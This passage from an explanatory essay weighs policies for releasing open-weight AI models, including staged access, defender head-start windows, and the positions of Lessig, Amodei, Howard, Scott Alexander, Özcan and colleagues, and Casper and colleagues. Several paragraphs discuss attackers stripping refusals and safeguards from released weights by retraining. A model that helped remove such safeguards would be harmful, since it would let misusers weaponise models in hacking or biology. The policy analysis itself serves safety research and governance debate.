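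A developer can also host a model on a server temporarily before publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could first offer fine-tuning as a service, without restricting customers' training data, to see what people would do with the weights. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai was giving selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. The weights were public within weeks.

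Such a head start is useful only if defenders finish their work before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need three months on average, then under the same constant-chance assumption and with Commey's rate for attackers, a three-week window would be long enough about 20 percent of the time, and a six-month window about 74 percent. The real numbers are unknown, but a short window is unlikely to achieve much unless defenders can act very quickly.

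### What people conclude about releasing weights

Because restrictions on released models are hard to maintain, some people oppose releasing dangerous models and others oppose restricting them. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and former board member of the Free Software Foundation, holds the first view. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he compares a capable open-weight model to a free bomb that may be impossible to defuse. He rejects the argument that openness will make AI safer because it made software safer, pointing out that nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country the bomb. He thought the models available when he spoke, when GPT-4 was a leading model, posed little risk. He said he might not worry if developers had safeguards that users couldn't remove, kill switches on chips and better ways to control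 AI.

The comparison with a bomb leaves out defence. A model that finds software flaws also helps the people who repair them, and the companies' letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, by its chief executive Dario Amodei, replies that this may not be true in biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a virus while a defence takes years. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells closed models and many of the signatories sell chips or publish open models. But Amodei's distinction is sound, and it makes Lessig's comparison more convincing for pathogens than for hacking. There is little public evidence so far of disaster from hacking. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that more than a month after the model's release, nobody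 had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. But a month is a short time, and a developer has no record of what attackers do with a model they run privately.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argues that nobody can make a general-purpose device that is impossible to misuse, whether a pen, a computer or an AI model. He says the only way to prevent misuse of AI models would be to withhold the weights and let the public use the models only through a narrow service. He argues that the few people with full access would then become enormously powerful, and that others would steal the weights or train their own models. Howard would rather regulate harmful uses and protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories.

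The evidence on tampering supports Howard's claim about misuse. But laws about use work only if someone can identify the user, and punishment comes too late for irreversible harm. Publication may be the last point at which anyone can prevent the worst harms. Howard's proposal to protect laboratories and DNA printers avoids this objection because it works whichever model a criminal uses.

The writer Scott Alexander takes a neutral position in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). He predicts that open weights probably won't be sustainable in the long run but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. He expects AI to make attacks somewhat worse before it makes them catastrophic, and governments to react strongly to the first small disaster. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which would give some warning. The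 main risk he identifies is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attack between the time AI doubles the danger and the time it multiplies it by a thousand.

Another problem with this plan is that a ban after the first disaster could stop new releases, but it couldn't remove the models that people had already downloaded. Waiting is therefore safe only if the models published before the ban can't be used for a much worse attack than the one that prompted it. That is plausible for hacking, where small attacks are common and would give early warning, but relying on it is riskier for biology.

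In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose deciding case by case how openly to release each model. Most models could stay open, while those above a risk threshold would need stronger evidence of safety. Access to a risky model with clear scientific value could be limited to verified researchers, who would either download it, as with the medical records in UK Biobank, or use it in a closed environment without getting the weights. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

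Verified downloads are the weakest part of this plan, because each researcher receives a complete copy and only one has to leak it. The closed environment avoids that risk, but it is a form of structured access. Standards restrain only the developers who follow them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in a separate article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, that OpenAI tested a deliberately altered version of gpt-oss before releasing the model, and that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without presenting comparable tests. Amodei also wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models and says it would have to be global, including China.

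Casper and colleagues treat the weak durability of restrictions mainly as a research problem. They want developers to filter training data, make tampering harder, release models in stages and test them after tampering. One can reply that making tampering harder achieves little if one person can do it and 10,000 people can use the result. Casper and colleagues are also unsure whether anyone can make models resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier.

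Their case for testing altered models doesn't depend on solving that problem. If a model is acceptably safe with its refusals removed and after any retraining an attacker could afford, how long its safeguards last matters little. If it isn't, the developer can filter the training data more thoroughly and test again, or keep the weights on a server or locked hardware. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with published results from such retraining before release.
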